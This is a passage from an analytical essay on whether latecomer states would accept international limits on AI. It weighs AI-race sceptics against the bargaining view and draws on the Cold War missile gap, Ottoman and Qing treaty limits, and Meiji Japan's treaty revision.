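The main objection to the bargaining view is that a guarantee is only a promise. The guarantor may change its mind or lack the means to help, and with AI its help might come too late. In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain promised to help defend France against a German attack. In 1933 a British cabinet committee was told that foreign inspections would expose Britain's weakness and show France that this promise was "of no use at all".

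A guarantee can be useful without being certain, which partly answers this objection. If the latecomer thinks its protector has only an even chance of acting, the guarantee is worth 0.5 instead of 1 in the game. The trust the latecomer needs in its rival still falls, from 0.4 to about 0.33.

Governments can also replace promises with steps that are hard to reverse. A leading state could deliver chips before the latecomer accepts a cap, though the latecomer would then have less to lose by cheating. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that an international AI laboratory could be built where any major power could destroy it, or that large training runs could require digital keys held by several states. Each state would then rely on its own power to stop a violation. Jervis describes a similar argument that some American analysts made around 1960. They thought the United States would be safer if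 Soviet missiles were harder to destroy, because Moscow would then have less to fear.

This reply works better for a middle power such as South Korea, which the United States can protect, than for China, which has no stronger ally. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that major powers have been unwilling to rely on coalitions of smaller ones. A bargain with China would therefore have to depend on parity and on each side keeping the means to respond if the other cheated.

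If the bargaining view is right, latecomers should have accepted limits more often when the terms addressed their actual fears. If a latecomer refused such an offer, or accepted it and then cheated, that would be evidence against the view. An accepted offer is weaker evidence for the view than it looks, because leaders may make generous offers mainly when relations have already improved.

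## The view that the AI race is overstated

Governments that refuse limits on AI often argue that they must not fall behind. Some sceptics think there is no race. Others think there is a race, but that a country can safely come second. Still others think falling behind is dangerous, but that governments refuse limits for other reasons and use the race as an excuse.

These claims have different consequences for a treaty. If there is no race, or if second place is safe, a government would lose little by accepting a cap. If governments are refusing a cap for reasons other than fear of falling behind, a security guarantee or compensation will not change their minds.

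### Whether there is a race

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued against the phrase "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He describes AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and thinks states are competing to use it across their economies. Military budgets fitted his account for some years. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon asked for about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, roughly 0.2 per cent of its total budget request.

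But Scharre accepts that countries may be in a race to adopt AI, and his examples show what can happen to countries that lose such a race. In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. Defensive modernizers were reacting to this change. A government could therefore agree with Scharre that the AI race is not an arms race and still fear losing it.

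Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, makes the narrower claim that China is not racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. In a 2025 paper quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, that its leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that there is no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They note that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry. They think the real race to AGI is between American companies.

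China's treatment of its own companies supports the view that the race is overstated. Since 2023 it has required developers to register AI models and test them before public release. The tests include thousands of politically or socially sensitive questions, and a model must give approved answers to at least 90 per cent of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some companies waited months for permission and others gave up on generative AI. A government that cared only about catching up would hardly have imposed these rules while its best models were far behind.

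The evidence is weaker on what China would do if it had more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Their restraint may therefore come from a shortage of chips and capital, and could end if the shortage did. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China also announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and a country can compete for leadership without aiming at AGI. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two real and "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

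Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs is often closer to Ferguson than his subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One", suggests. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) argues that the contest between the United States and China is "genuinely first-past-the-post", but he is sceptical that the idea of a race applies to other states. No other state can control every layer of the technology, from chips to models, but he thinks none needs to, because models anyone can download have kept catching up with the best ones within months. He therefore advises other governments to stop chasing the frontier and choose carefully whom to depend on.

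If Späth is right, a middle power should worry much less about a cap on training giant models than about losing access to other countries' models. He warns that others could stop catching up if leading companies find ways to prevent replication of their models. Governments could also prevent this catch-up. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw draft Chinese export controls as a possible turn away from China's support for open models.

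### Whether second place is dangerous

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most developed argument that inventing a technology first matters less than people think, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country overtakes its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than they do, whereas many scholars believed it did so by dominating the newest industries. Spreading a technology this way takes large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

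Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and new manufacturing methods across many industries. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. Computers then spread more widely and quickly through the American economy than through Japan's, and the American economy boomed in the 1990s. Ding gives less weight to China's research spending, papers and patents than to its weaker software engineering and slower adoption by businesses, and concludes that the United States was better placed in AI when he wrote.

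His theory implies that limits on buying chips or using AI in industry would harm a latecomer more than a cap on training the most advanced models, which would leave it free to spread existing ones. The theory also weakens part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case, because if countries win by spreading AI through their economies, the AI+ Initiative may be a serious attempt to win.

Reviewers raised several objections to the book in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner argues that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. He adds that the effects take decades, far longer than politicians plan for. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States but that China is, which would make Japan a poor guide to China.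 Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is different because it could drive its own spread. Ding also focuses on economic competition, whereas a state that is behind may worry more about being attacked or coerced before the economic effects arrive.

Other writers doubt that winning a technology race gives a lasting advantage. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) points out that victories in earlier races did not last long or mean much. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, for example, ended after only four years. A Lowy Institute commentary recommends the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, and objects that "race" implies a finish line.

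In the game from the competition view, a state that limited its AI while its rival built got 0. Suppose that second place is fairly safe, so that it gets 2.5 instead. If its rival builds, it now does better by limiting, because a race gives it only 2. But if its rival limits, it still does better by building, because leading alone is worth 4 and mutual limits only 3. Each side would then hope that the other holds back. Limiting becomes the better choice in every case only if the value of leading alone also falls below 3. So governments would have to believe both that second place is safe and that first place is worth less than they hope.

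### Whether fear explains the refusals

Company lobbying is the best-documented rival explanation. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project", and one official later decided the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024, according to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on President Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules.

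Transformer has its own interests, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic, as the article discloses. The documents and quotations are still good evidence that companies cite the race to oppose rules they would dislike anyway, but weaker evidence that the argument works. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses. Companies also cite the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls to keep China behind, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Nearly all of this lobbying concerned domestic rules, since no government has put a binding international cap on AI to a vote.

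Some governments dislike international bodies whatever the subject. The United States is the only member of the United Nations that has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and fear of falling behind technologically cannot explain that. Other governments may refuse to join AI agreements because they doubt that inspectors could catch cheating.

Each explanation suggests different behaviour:

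| Main reason for refusing | What the government would probably do | What might change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind | Reject a freeze but consider a limit that lets it catch up | Guarantees, parity or compensation |
| Company lobbying | Resist domestic AI rules as well | A change in what companies want, or in their influence |
| Dislike of international bodies | Accept domestic rules but reject unrelated treaties | A direct deal with one rival, with no new organisation |
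| Doubts about verification | Accept limits it can check for itself | Better inspections |

In practice the reasons overlap. Lobbyists chose the argument about China because officials already feared China, so some of the lobbyists' influence depends on that fear.

### Whether talk of a race changes public opinion

If race rhetoric defeats regulation by turning voters against it, survey experiments should show the effect. The closest test is a 2018 experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe on 2,000 American adults, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. The first urged America to stay ahead of China, the second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on the same risk and on using AI for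 the good of all people. Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

The article about staying ahead did little to change opinions. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. On average people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). But everyone first read about an arms race, so the experiment could not compare people who had heard of a race with people who had not. It also included no direct question about regulation.

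More recent surveys ask about regulation but do not vary the framing. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that, when forced to choose, most American voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries in which people compared packages of rules with randomly varied features. They tended to prefer safety to innovation, and international rules to national ones.

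RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Many people evidently want their country both to lead in AI and to have rules for it. If talk of a race does defeat limits on AI, it probably does so mainly by influencing officials and legislators, whom these surveys did not cover. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

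### The missile gap

The United States has badly misjudged a race before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and it soon launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Officials feared that Moscow could then destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate in strength.

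Soviet leaders encouraged the fear. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact, as Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, describe. The evidence pointed the other way. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies lowered their forecasts. They remained far too high:

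| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers that existed | Agencies' forecast (February 1960) | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Khrushchev had decided to deploy only a few of the clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones. American analysts assumed he would build quickly because he could, and they did not treat the lack of visible launch sites as evidence that there were none. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the Air Force could argue that the missiles were somewhere else. In the JFK Library's conference record, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan noted that the same number, 500, had appeared in an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, analysts decided that Moscow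 must be building missiles instead.

Several groups gained from the mistaken belief in a missile gap. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and the Democrats wanted to make a Republican president look weak. John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, and he still benefited from doubt about it after the CIA's director briefed him in July. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the director would not say how American missiles compared with Soviet ones and referred him to the Defense Department. Khrushchev gained too, because he knew he was behind and feared that the Americans would exploit his weakness.

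Better evidence, much of it from satellites, ended the scare. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, from September 1961, cut the estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief still insisted there were about 50, partly because he thought Soviet foreign policy was too aggressive for a country with so few. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

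By then the fear had affected policy. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for money to build missile submarines faster and expand production of the new Minuteman missile. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later told him that the myth "did great harm to the nation". Both governments still showed some restraint, observing an informal moratorium on nuclear tests from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

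Americans may be making a similar mistake about AI. American companies make the strongest models, but when the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, as EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* noted.

### Why a mistaken fear still matters

The main reply to the sceptics is that governments act on what they believe. Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees, and calls the story of a race to dominance a "dangerous fiction" partly because it could be self-fulfilling. The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI plan by announcing a race for global dominance. A participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules. Scharre also worried in 2021 that armies would cut corners on testing if they believed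 they were in a race.

If the fear is mistaken, information can calm it, as satellite photographs eventually calmed fears of a missile gap. But a photograph of a data centre cannot show how capable its models are, so a government may find an AI gap harder to disprove.

Some of the sceptics' arguments are also dated. Scharre wrote before ChatGPT existed, and Ding's reassurance depends on new technologies taking decades to change the balance of power. Späth describes how the Pentagon's Maven system, which uses Anthropic's Claude, helped planners choose over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. In testing, a targeting team of 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000 who did the same work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI is already affecting war, well before it has spread through the whole economy. But Iran was a much weaker opponent, so its experience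 is weak evidence of the danger to a country whose models are only months behind.

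## The Ottoman and Qing empires: limits imposed by stronger powers

The Ottoman and Qing governments knew they were behind because they kept losing wars to stronger powers. Both tried to catch up under treaties that restricted their tariffs, courts or weapons. Through long experience with these treaties, both learned how international law worked for a weaker state.

### Ottoman reform and its price

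Sultan Selim III founded a new infantry corps in the 1790s, trained in European drill and funded by its own treasury. The Janissaries, the old standing infantry, had become a political force in Istanbul and saw the corps as a threat to their incomes and privileges. They and their auxiliaries rebelled in 1807. Selim disbanded the new corps to save himself, but the rebels deposed him anyway.

His cousin Mahmud II waited until 1826 to announce another European-style army. The Janissaries mutinied, as he had expected, and his artillery shelled their barracks and killed thousands. Russia went to war with the empire in 1828, before Mahmud had time to train a proper replacement for them, and won the next year. Reform had weakened the empire before it could strengthen it, so a reforming government has good reason to fear attack while its reforms are half finished.

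Mahmud also accepted limits on his trade policy in an 1838 convention with Britain. It set duties for British merchants at 5 per cent on imports and 12 per cent on exports, and required the empire to abolish state monopolies. Mahmud signed because he wanted British help against Muhammad Ali, who governed Egypt in the Sultan's name and had conquered Syria with an army funded partly through monopolies. But Mahmud's successors could not raise import duties without foreign consent, and by 1907 they had raised them to only 11 per cent.

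In 1839 the Egyptians routed the Ottoman army again. That November the new sultan, Abdülmecid, opened the Tanzimat with an edict that promised his subjects security of life and property, regular taxes and fairer conscription. He meant it partly for European governments, whose help he urgently needed.

### The cap on Egypt's army

The powers capped Muhammad Ali's armed forces, an early example of such a limit on a modernizer. Comanos, an American diplomat in Egypt, later sent Washington translations of the agreements. *Mr. Comanos to Mr. Evarts* reports that Muhammad Ali commanded at least 140,000 men in 1839 and also held the entire Ottoman fleet, which its admiral had handed over to him.

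In July 1840 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed with the Sultan to offer Muhammad Ali hereditary rule of Egypt, and southern Syria for life, if he accepted within ten days and withdrew from everywhere else. He refused, British and Austrian ships bombarded Beirut and Acre, and he lost the offer of southern Syria. The Sultan then confirmed him as governor of Egypt but limited his peacetime army to 18,000 men and barred him from building warships without permission.

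Muhammad Ali was able to negotiate the other terms. The first decree, in February 1841, let the Sultan choose which of Muhammad Ali's sons would succeed him, took a quarter of Egypt's revenue and allowed him to appoint only junior officers. After he objected and the powers interceded, the final decree in June gave the succession to the eldest, replaced the revenue share with a fixed tribute and let him promote officers up to colonel. The cap on his army stayed, and hereditary rule would end at once if he or his heirs broke any condition.

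Muhammad Ali gave up nearly nine-tenths of his army, and in return his family kept the throne, which it held until 1953. But he agreed after the powers had shown him what would happen if he refused. Egypt was also legally an Ottoman province, so the cap on its army was a condition of a governor's appointment, backed by foreign fleets, and only loosely resembles a treaty limit between states.

### The bargain of 1856

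The Ottomans' best treaty came after the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which Britain, France and Sardinia fought beside them against Russia. In Article VII of the *Treaty of Paris of 1856*, the European signatories admitted the Ottoman government to the "Public Law and System (Concert) of Europe". The concert was the great powers' habit of settling major disputes together. The signatories also promised to respect the empire's independence and territory, jointly guaranteed that promise, and agreed to treat any violation as "a question of general interest", but the article did not commit them to fight.

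Two further articles gave the Ottomans some protection against pressure. One required any power in a dispute with the Ottoman government to let the other signatories mediate before it used force. In the other, the signatories agreed that receiving a copy of the Sultan's recent edict, which promised his Christian subjects better treatment, gave them no right to interfere in the empire's internal affairs.

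The treaty also closed the Black Sea to warships "in perpetuity", and Russia and the Ottomans promised to keep no naval arsenals on its coast. A separate convention allowed each of them six steamships of up to 800 tons and four smaller vessels for coastal duties. Neither could change these terms without the consent of all the signatories.

The treaty therefore combined a security guarantee, parity and recognition of equal status, three of the terms that the bargaining view recommends. Two weeks later Britain, France and Austria signed a second treaty, guaranteeing the empire "jointly and severally" and agreeing to treat any breach of the Paris treaty as a cause for war. UK Parliament's *Treaty between Great Britain, Austria, and France* lists only those three as parties, so the Ottomans had no right to invoke this stronger guarantee.

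The Ottomans' equal status was also limited in practice. In a British parliamentary speech recorded in Hansard, the Duke of Argyll, a Liberal politician, said that European governments still refused to let Ottoman courts try European citizens. He added that these governments interfered in Ottoman affairs so routinely that one British ambassador had complained about the cost of the Sultan's daughter's wedding.

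### How Russia threw off the Black Sea clauses

Russia was now a latecomer too. Defeat in the Crimean War had exposed its backwardness, and Tsar Alexander II began legal and administrative reforms. The historian M. S. Anderson, quoted in *Treaty of London (1871)*, called the demilitarisation of the Black Sea "extremely harsh and unprecedented". It was harsh, but it had some precedent, since Napoleon had capped Prussia's army at 42,000 men in 1808.

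On 31 October 1870 the Russian chancellor, Alexander Gorchakov, told the powers that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the Black Sea clauses of the 1856 settlement. Oakes and Mowat (1918) point out that Metz had surrendered to the Germans four days earlier. France, one of the settlement's two main defenders, could not respond. Prussia supported Russia in return for Russia's friendly neutrality during the wars that united Germany, and Britain could do little more than protest.

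Gorchakov argued that the limit was equal only on paper. In the translation The Times printed as *The Treaty of 1856*, he complained that Russia had disarmed in the Black Sea while the Ottomans could keep any number of warships just outside it, in the Straits and the Aegean, and Britain and France could gather fleets in the Mediterranean. The Straits were closed to foreign warships only while the Sultan was at peace, so in a war he could let his allies' ships through to attack Russia's undefended coast.

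Oakes and Mowat think he had a fair case for renegotiation but no right to cancel the clauses alone. They are less convinced by his claim that others had already broken the treaty. He complained, for example, that Moldavia and Wallachia had united as Romania, but the treaty protected the provinces' existing privileges and did not forbid new ones.

His point about the Straits also applies to other limits. A cap on the computing power inside each country's borders would be just as uneven if one side could use data centres in allied countries and the other could not.

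At a conference in London early in 1871, the powers, including Russia and the Ottomans, declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the other parties' consent. They then gave that consent in a new treaty, which abolished the Black Sea limits for both countries. As partial compensation, it let the Sultan open the Straits to friendly warships in peacetime if he needed them to enforce the rest of the 1856 settlement. As a critic in the House of Commons complained, according to Hansard, Russia had never withdrawn its announcement that it was no longer bound by the limits, and had called it "irrevocable".

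### What the guarantee was worth in 1877–78

British ministers had doubts about the guarantee even before Gorchakov acted. On 6 October 1870 the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, suggested warning the Ottomans that in some circumstances they could not rely on British help, and that their real safety lay in the loyalty of their own subjects.

Those circumstances arose in 1875, when Christians in Herzegovina revolted. The next year Ottoman forces put down an uprising in Bulgaria with massacres that turned much of British opinion against the empire. European governments drew up reforms and wanted an international commission to enforce them. The Ottoman government refused, arguing correctly that the powers had promised in 1856 not to interfere. Russia declared war in April 1877.

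Three weeks later Lord Derby, by then foreign secretary, explained to the House of Lords why Britain would stay neutral. He had already told the Lords that Britain's obligations under the three-power treaty were to France and Austria alone, and he was sure neither would call on it to fight. According to the debate in Hansard, he would not cancel the treaty either, because Europe might take that as a sign that Britain did not care what happened next.

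The guarantee had three weaknesses: the Ottomans could not invoke the treaty that promised war, each guarantor could wait for the others to act, and the guarantee covered only attack from outside, although the most likely cause of war was a revolt inside the empire. Argyll argued that it had never protected the Ottomans from the results of their own misrule. Others had read it more strictly. According to Hansard, the British diplomat Odo Russell wrote during the Franco-Prussian War that Britain would have to fight for the empire with or without its partners.

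The 1856 settlement still had some value. When Russia was close to Constantinople in January 1878, Britain insisted that no peace changing the existing treaties would be valid without the other signatories' consent, as Hansard records. It also sent a fleet through the Dardanelles. The Russian peace terms would have created a Bulgaria stretching from the Danube to the Aegean. At the Congress of Berlin that summer, the powers limited Bulgaria to the land north of the Balkan mountains and left the province to the south under the Sultan.

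But the protectors also took control of Ottoman territory. Austria occupied Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Britain took over the administration of Cyprus in exchange for a new promise to defend the Sultan's Asian territory against Russia. In 1880 the prime minister, Disraeli, told the Lords that treaties like the three-power guarantee were "something like Peerages in abeyance", meaning noble titles that nobody holds but that could be revived. Lord Kimberley replied that the guarantee was dead, and that it was dangerous to let governments act on such treaties only when it suited them, according to Hansard.

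The Ottoman Empire had borrowed abroad since the Crimean War and defaulted in 1875. In 1881 the Sultan agreed to let a council that mainly represented foreign bondholders collect and control the revenue from several taxes, including those on salt and tobacco. In return, the creditors cut the debt by almost half.

In August 1914 Britain, France and Russia offered a joint written guarantee of the Ottoman Empire's independence and territory if it stayed neutral. The Ottoman government had already signed a secret alliance with Germany, so memories of 1877 cannot fully explain what followed. It is still telling that in September, with Europe at war, the government simply announced the abolition of foreigners' legal privileges. Much as Gorchakov had done in 1870, it cancelled unequal terms when the other parties were too busy to enforce them. In October it attacked Russia.

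### Qing China: arsenals without a treaty limit

China's first treaty limits covered trade. After losing the First Opium War to Britain in 1842, the Qing accepted fixed duties, which settled at around 5 per cent, and China did not regain control of its tariff until 1929. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, note that duties on trade were a convenient tax, because they hurt ordinary people less than a land tax and the court could keep the money away from provincial officials. Still, the limits may have done less damage than this suggests, since Japan had similar ones and paid for its reforms mainly by taxing land.

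Qing officials learned to use international law when it suited them. In 1864, after an American missionary had translated a standard textbook on the subject, they cited its rules to protest against Prussia's seizure of Danish ships in Chinese waters. Prussia released the ships. But in this dispute the law supported China's interests, and little was at stake.

After a second defeat in 1860, reformers in the self-strengthening movement built an arsenal in Shanghai and a shipyard in Fuzhou. Li Hongzhang's northern fleet had two German-built battleships, each larger than anything in Japan's navy. Japan defeated the fleet off the Yalu River in September 1894 and captured what was left of it the following February.

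No treaty capped China's weapons in those decades, so its weakness mainly had other causes. Haym and Motin report that conservatives stopped self-strengthening from becoming national policy, and that officials lost interest in deeper military reform after putting down the Taiping Rebellion in 1864. The court allowed no railways until 1889.

In 1900 foreign armies occupied Beijing to crush the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement that the Qing court had supported. In the Boxer Protocol of 1901, the Qing agreed to ban imports of arms, and of materials used only to make them, for two years, a term the powers could extend. American export controls today similarly cover chip-making equipment as well as chips. The Qing also had to raze the forts at Dagu and others that could block the route from Beijing to the sea, let foreign troops guard that route, and pay 450 million taels of silver over 39 years.

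The ban did not stop modernization. The fall of Beijing had discredited the conservatives, and the Empress Dowager Cixi had called for reforms in January, eight months before the protocol. In the same year, the government began reorganising the army along Western and Japanese lines. Shen Jiaben, who was in charge of revising the laws, hoped that a Western-style legal system would persuade foreign governments to give up their courts in China. The dynasty fell in 1911–12, and Britain and the United States kept the right to hold their own courts there until 1943.

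### Why China reformed more slowly than Japan

Haym and Motin attribute the delay to embeddedness, meaning how firmly a state's old practices are rooted. They argue that the longer a state has been dominant, the harder it is for its leaders to believe that its methods have failed. Embeddedness also affects the unity of the elites who must carry out reforms. Reform will be weak unless leaders favour change and elites unite behind it.

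China had been Asia's strongest state for centuries, and in the 1860s many of its officials still believed it could beat the Europeans if it chose to. When the leadership accepted deep reform around 1900, provincial officials resisted it. Japan had long been weak, so its leaders had less of this confidence to overcome, and its new rulers agreed on the main aim despite quarrels and a samurai rebellion. Haym and Motin add that, based on geography alone, one would expect China to reform more readily than Japan, since China had long land borders with expanding empires and Japan was protected by the sea.

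Their own evidence suggests other causes too. The Taiping Rebellion forced the court to let provincial leaders raise armies, which permanently weakened it. The court avoided raising land taxes for fear of revolt. Many Chinese regarded the Manchu dynasty as foreign, so it could not appeal to nationalism as Japan's leaders did. With only two cases, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from centuries of dominance.

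Haym and Motin briefly extend the theory to the Ottomans. They say that memories of past glory kept the empire's leaders attached to old methods until defeat by Russia in 1828–29 shook them, and that the reforms of 1839 came too late. The dates don't fit this account well, because two sultans had already seen the problem. Selim began his new army more than thirty years before the defeat, and Mahmud destroyed the Janissaries two years before the war started.

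The theory's account of elites fits better, because a privileged group tied to the old system did stop Selim. But the Janissaries may have been defending their incomes more than any belief in Ottoman superiority. Haym and Motin allow for such interest groups, which makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. They also treat resistance to reform as the sign that old practices are embedded, so their explanation of that resistance risks being circular.

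If they are right about beliefs, the state most likely to misjudge a shift in power is the one that has led longest. Latecomers used to weakness should notice sooner and move faster, and they may also be quicker to suspect that a proposed limit is meant to keep them weak.

### Whether they could have refused

A limit is imposed if the state's alternative to signing is a war it is already losing, and negotiated if it could walk away and be roughly as safe as before. Most of these limits were closer to the first kind:

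| Limit | State bound | Could it have refused? | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 trade terms | Ottoman Empire | Yes, but it would have risked losing British support | Help against Muhammad Ali |
| 1841 army cap | Egypt | No, it refused in 1840 and the powers attacked | Hereditary rule |
| 1856 Black Sea clauses | Russia | Only by continuing a losing war | Peace and the return of Sevastopol |
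| 1856 Black Sea clauses | Ottoman Empire | Perhaps, though it depended on its allies | A guarantee, and no Russian fleet nearby |
| 1842 tariff terms | China | No | An end to the war |
| 1901 arms-import ban and razed forts | China | No, foreign troops held Beijing | Withdrawal of most foreign troops |

These cases therefore provide useful evidence of how long imposed limits last, but little evidence of whether latecomers reject limits they are free to reject. Russia kept the Black Sea clauses for fourteen years and dropped them as soon as France could not fight. This supports the view that competition eventually leads states to abandon limits, but only limits they never wanted.

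The limit on the Ottomans' own Black Sea navy is the closest case here to a negotiated limit. It bound Russia, their main enemy, equally and came with a guarantee and a promise of equal status, and Russia later ended it. The case supports the bargaining view only modestly, because the limit constrained the Ottomans little while they could keep a fleet just outside the Black Sea. The guarantee is a much worse precedent. A government offered a similar guarantee today would want the right to invoke it and to know what the guarantors would do if the war began with a revolt at home.

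## Japan: from unequal treaties to naval limits and out of them

Stronger powers imposed limits on Japan in the 1850s. Japan negotiated its way out of them over the next half-century, accepted new limits in 1922, and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave those too. Few other cases show as fully why a latecomer might sign a treaty that keeps it behind and why it might later withdraw.

After Perry returned in 1854, the shogun's government opened two ports to American ships. In 1858 it signed trade treaties with the United States, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France. These confined trade to certain ports, took away Japan's control of its tariffs, and put foreigners under the jurisdiction of their own consuls instead of Japanese judges. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Imperial Japan defeated Tsarist Russia & Qing China*, the historian Sarah Paine points out that each treaty also had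 a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave every power any concession that one of them won. Getting out of the treaties was harder, because Japan needed all the powers to agree. In 1878 the United States offered to give back control of tariffs if the other powers did the same, but they refused.

### Legal reform in exchange for treaty revision

The reformers who took power in 1868 decided to change Japan first and ask for better treaties afterwards. *Meiji Japan through Contemporary Sources* reprints the letter in which the emperor told foreign governments that Japan would study their institutions and adopt the most suitable, to reach a "status equal to that of the civilized nations". In December 1871, Prince Iwakura Tomomi set out with about a hundred officials, scholars and students on a study tour of the United States and Europe. The envoys were tempted to hurry, and in March 1872 they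 opened treaty talks with the Secretary of State in Washington, according to JACAR, Japan's digital archive of historical records. Two of them sailed home to get full negotiating powers, but the talks still failed.

In Berlin in 1873, Bismarck told the mission that great powers appealed to international law when it benefited them, but "would simply change tack and use military force" when it did not. He said that small states that kept every rule, as Prussia once had, still could not protect their independence. Bismarck had his own reasons for saying this. He had just beaten France, and *To Adopt a Small or Large State Mentality* (2020) recounts that he went on to recommend Prussia as Japan's best friend.

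His listeners were cautious at first. When colleagues at home wanted to invade Korea, Okubo Toshimichi, one of the mission's leaders, argued that a war would leave Japan unable to repay its British loans and give Britain a pretext to interfere. He thought revising the treaties was more urgent. But in 1876 Japan sent warships to Korea and forced it to sign a treaty much like the ones Japan was trying to escape.

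Some Japanese wanted a different path. The mission had admired Switzerland, which was neutral, prosperous and well armed. In 1887 Nakae Chomin, who had travelled with the mission as a student, published a dialogue among three drinkers. One wants Japan to disarm and rely on moral principle, another wants to buy battleships and conquer a large, weak neighbour, and their host prefers peace and an alliance with China. By the end of the century, supporters of expansion had largely won the argument.

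Only two of the main reforms Paine lists for 1869 to 1890, conscription and a general staff, were military. The others included compulsory schooling, a central bank, a cabinet, a constitution, a parliament and Western-style courts. Esenbel, in *Remarks on the modernization of Japan and Turkey*, argues that Meiji leaders designed each reform with treaty revision in mind, while Ottoman officials, under much heavier pressure, often settled for room to manoeuvre within their treaties.

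Britain signed a revised treaty with Japan on 16 July 1894. It agreed to close its consular courts there in 1899, and Japan was to have its new legal codes in force by then. In return, Japan would let British subjects live and trade outside the treaty ports. The other powers followed, and Japan recovered full control of its tariffs in 1911.

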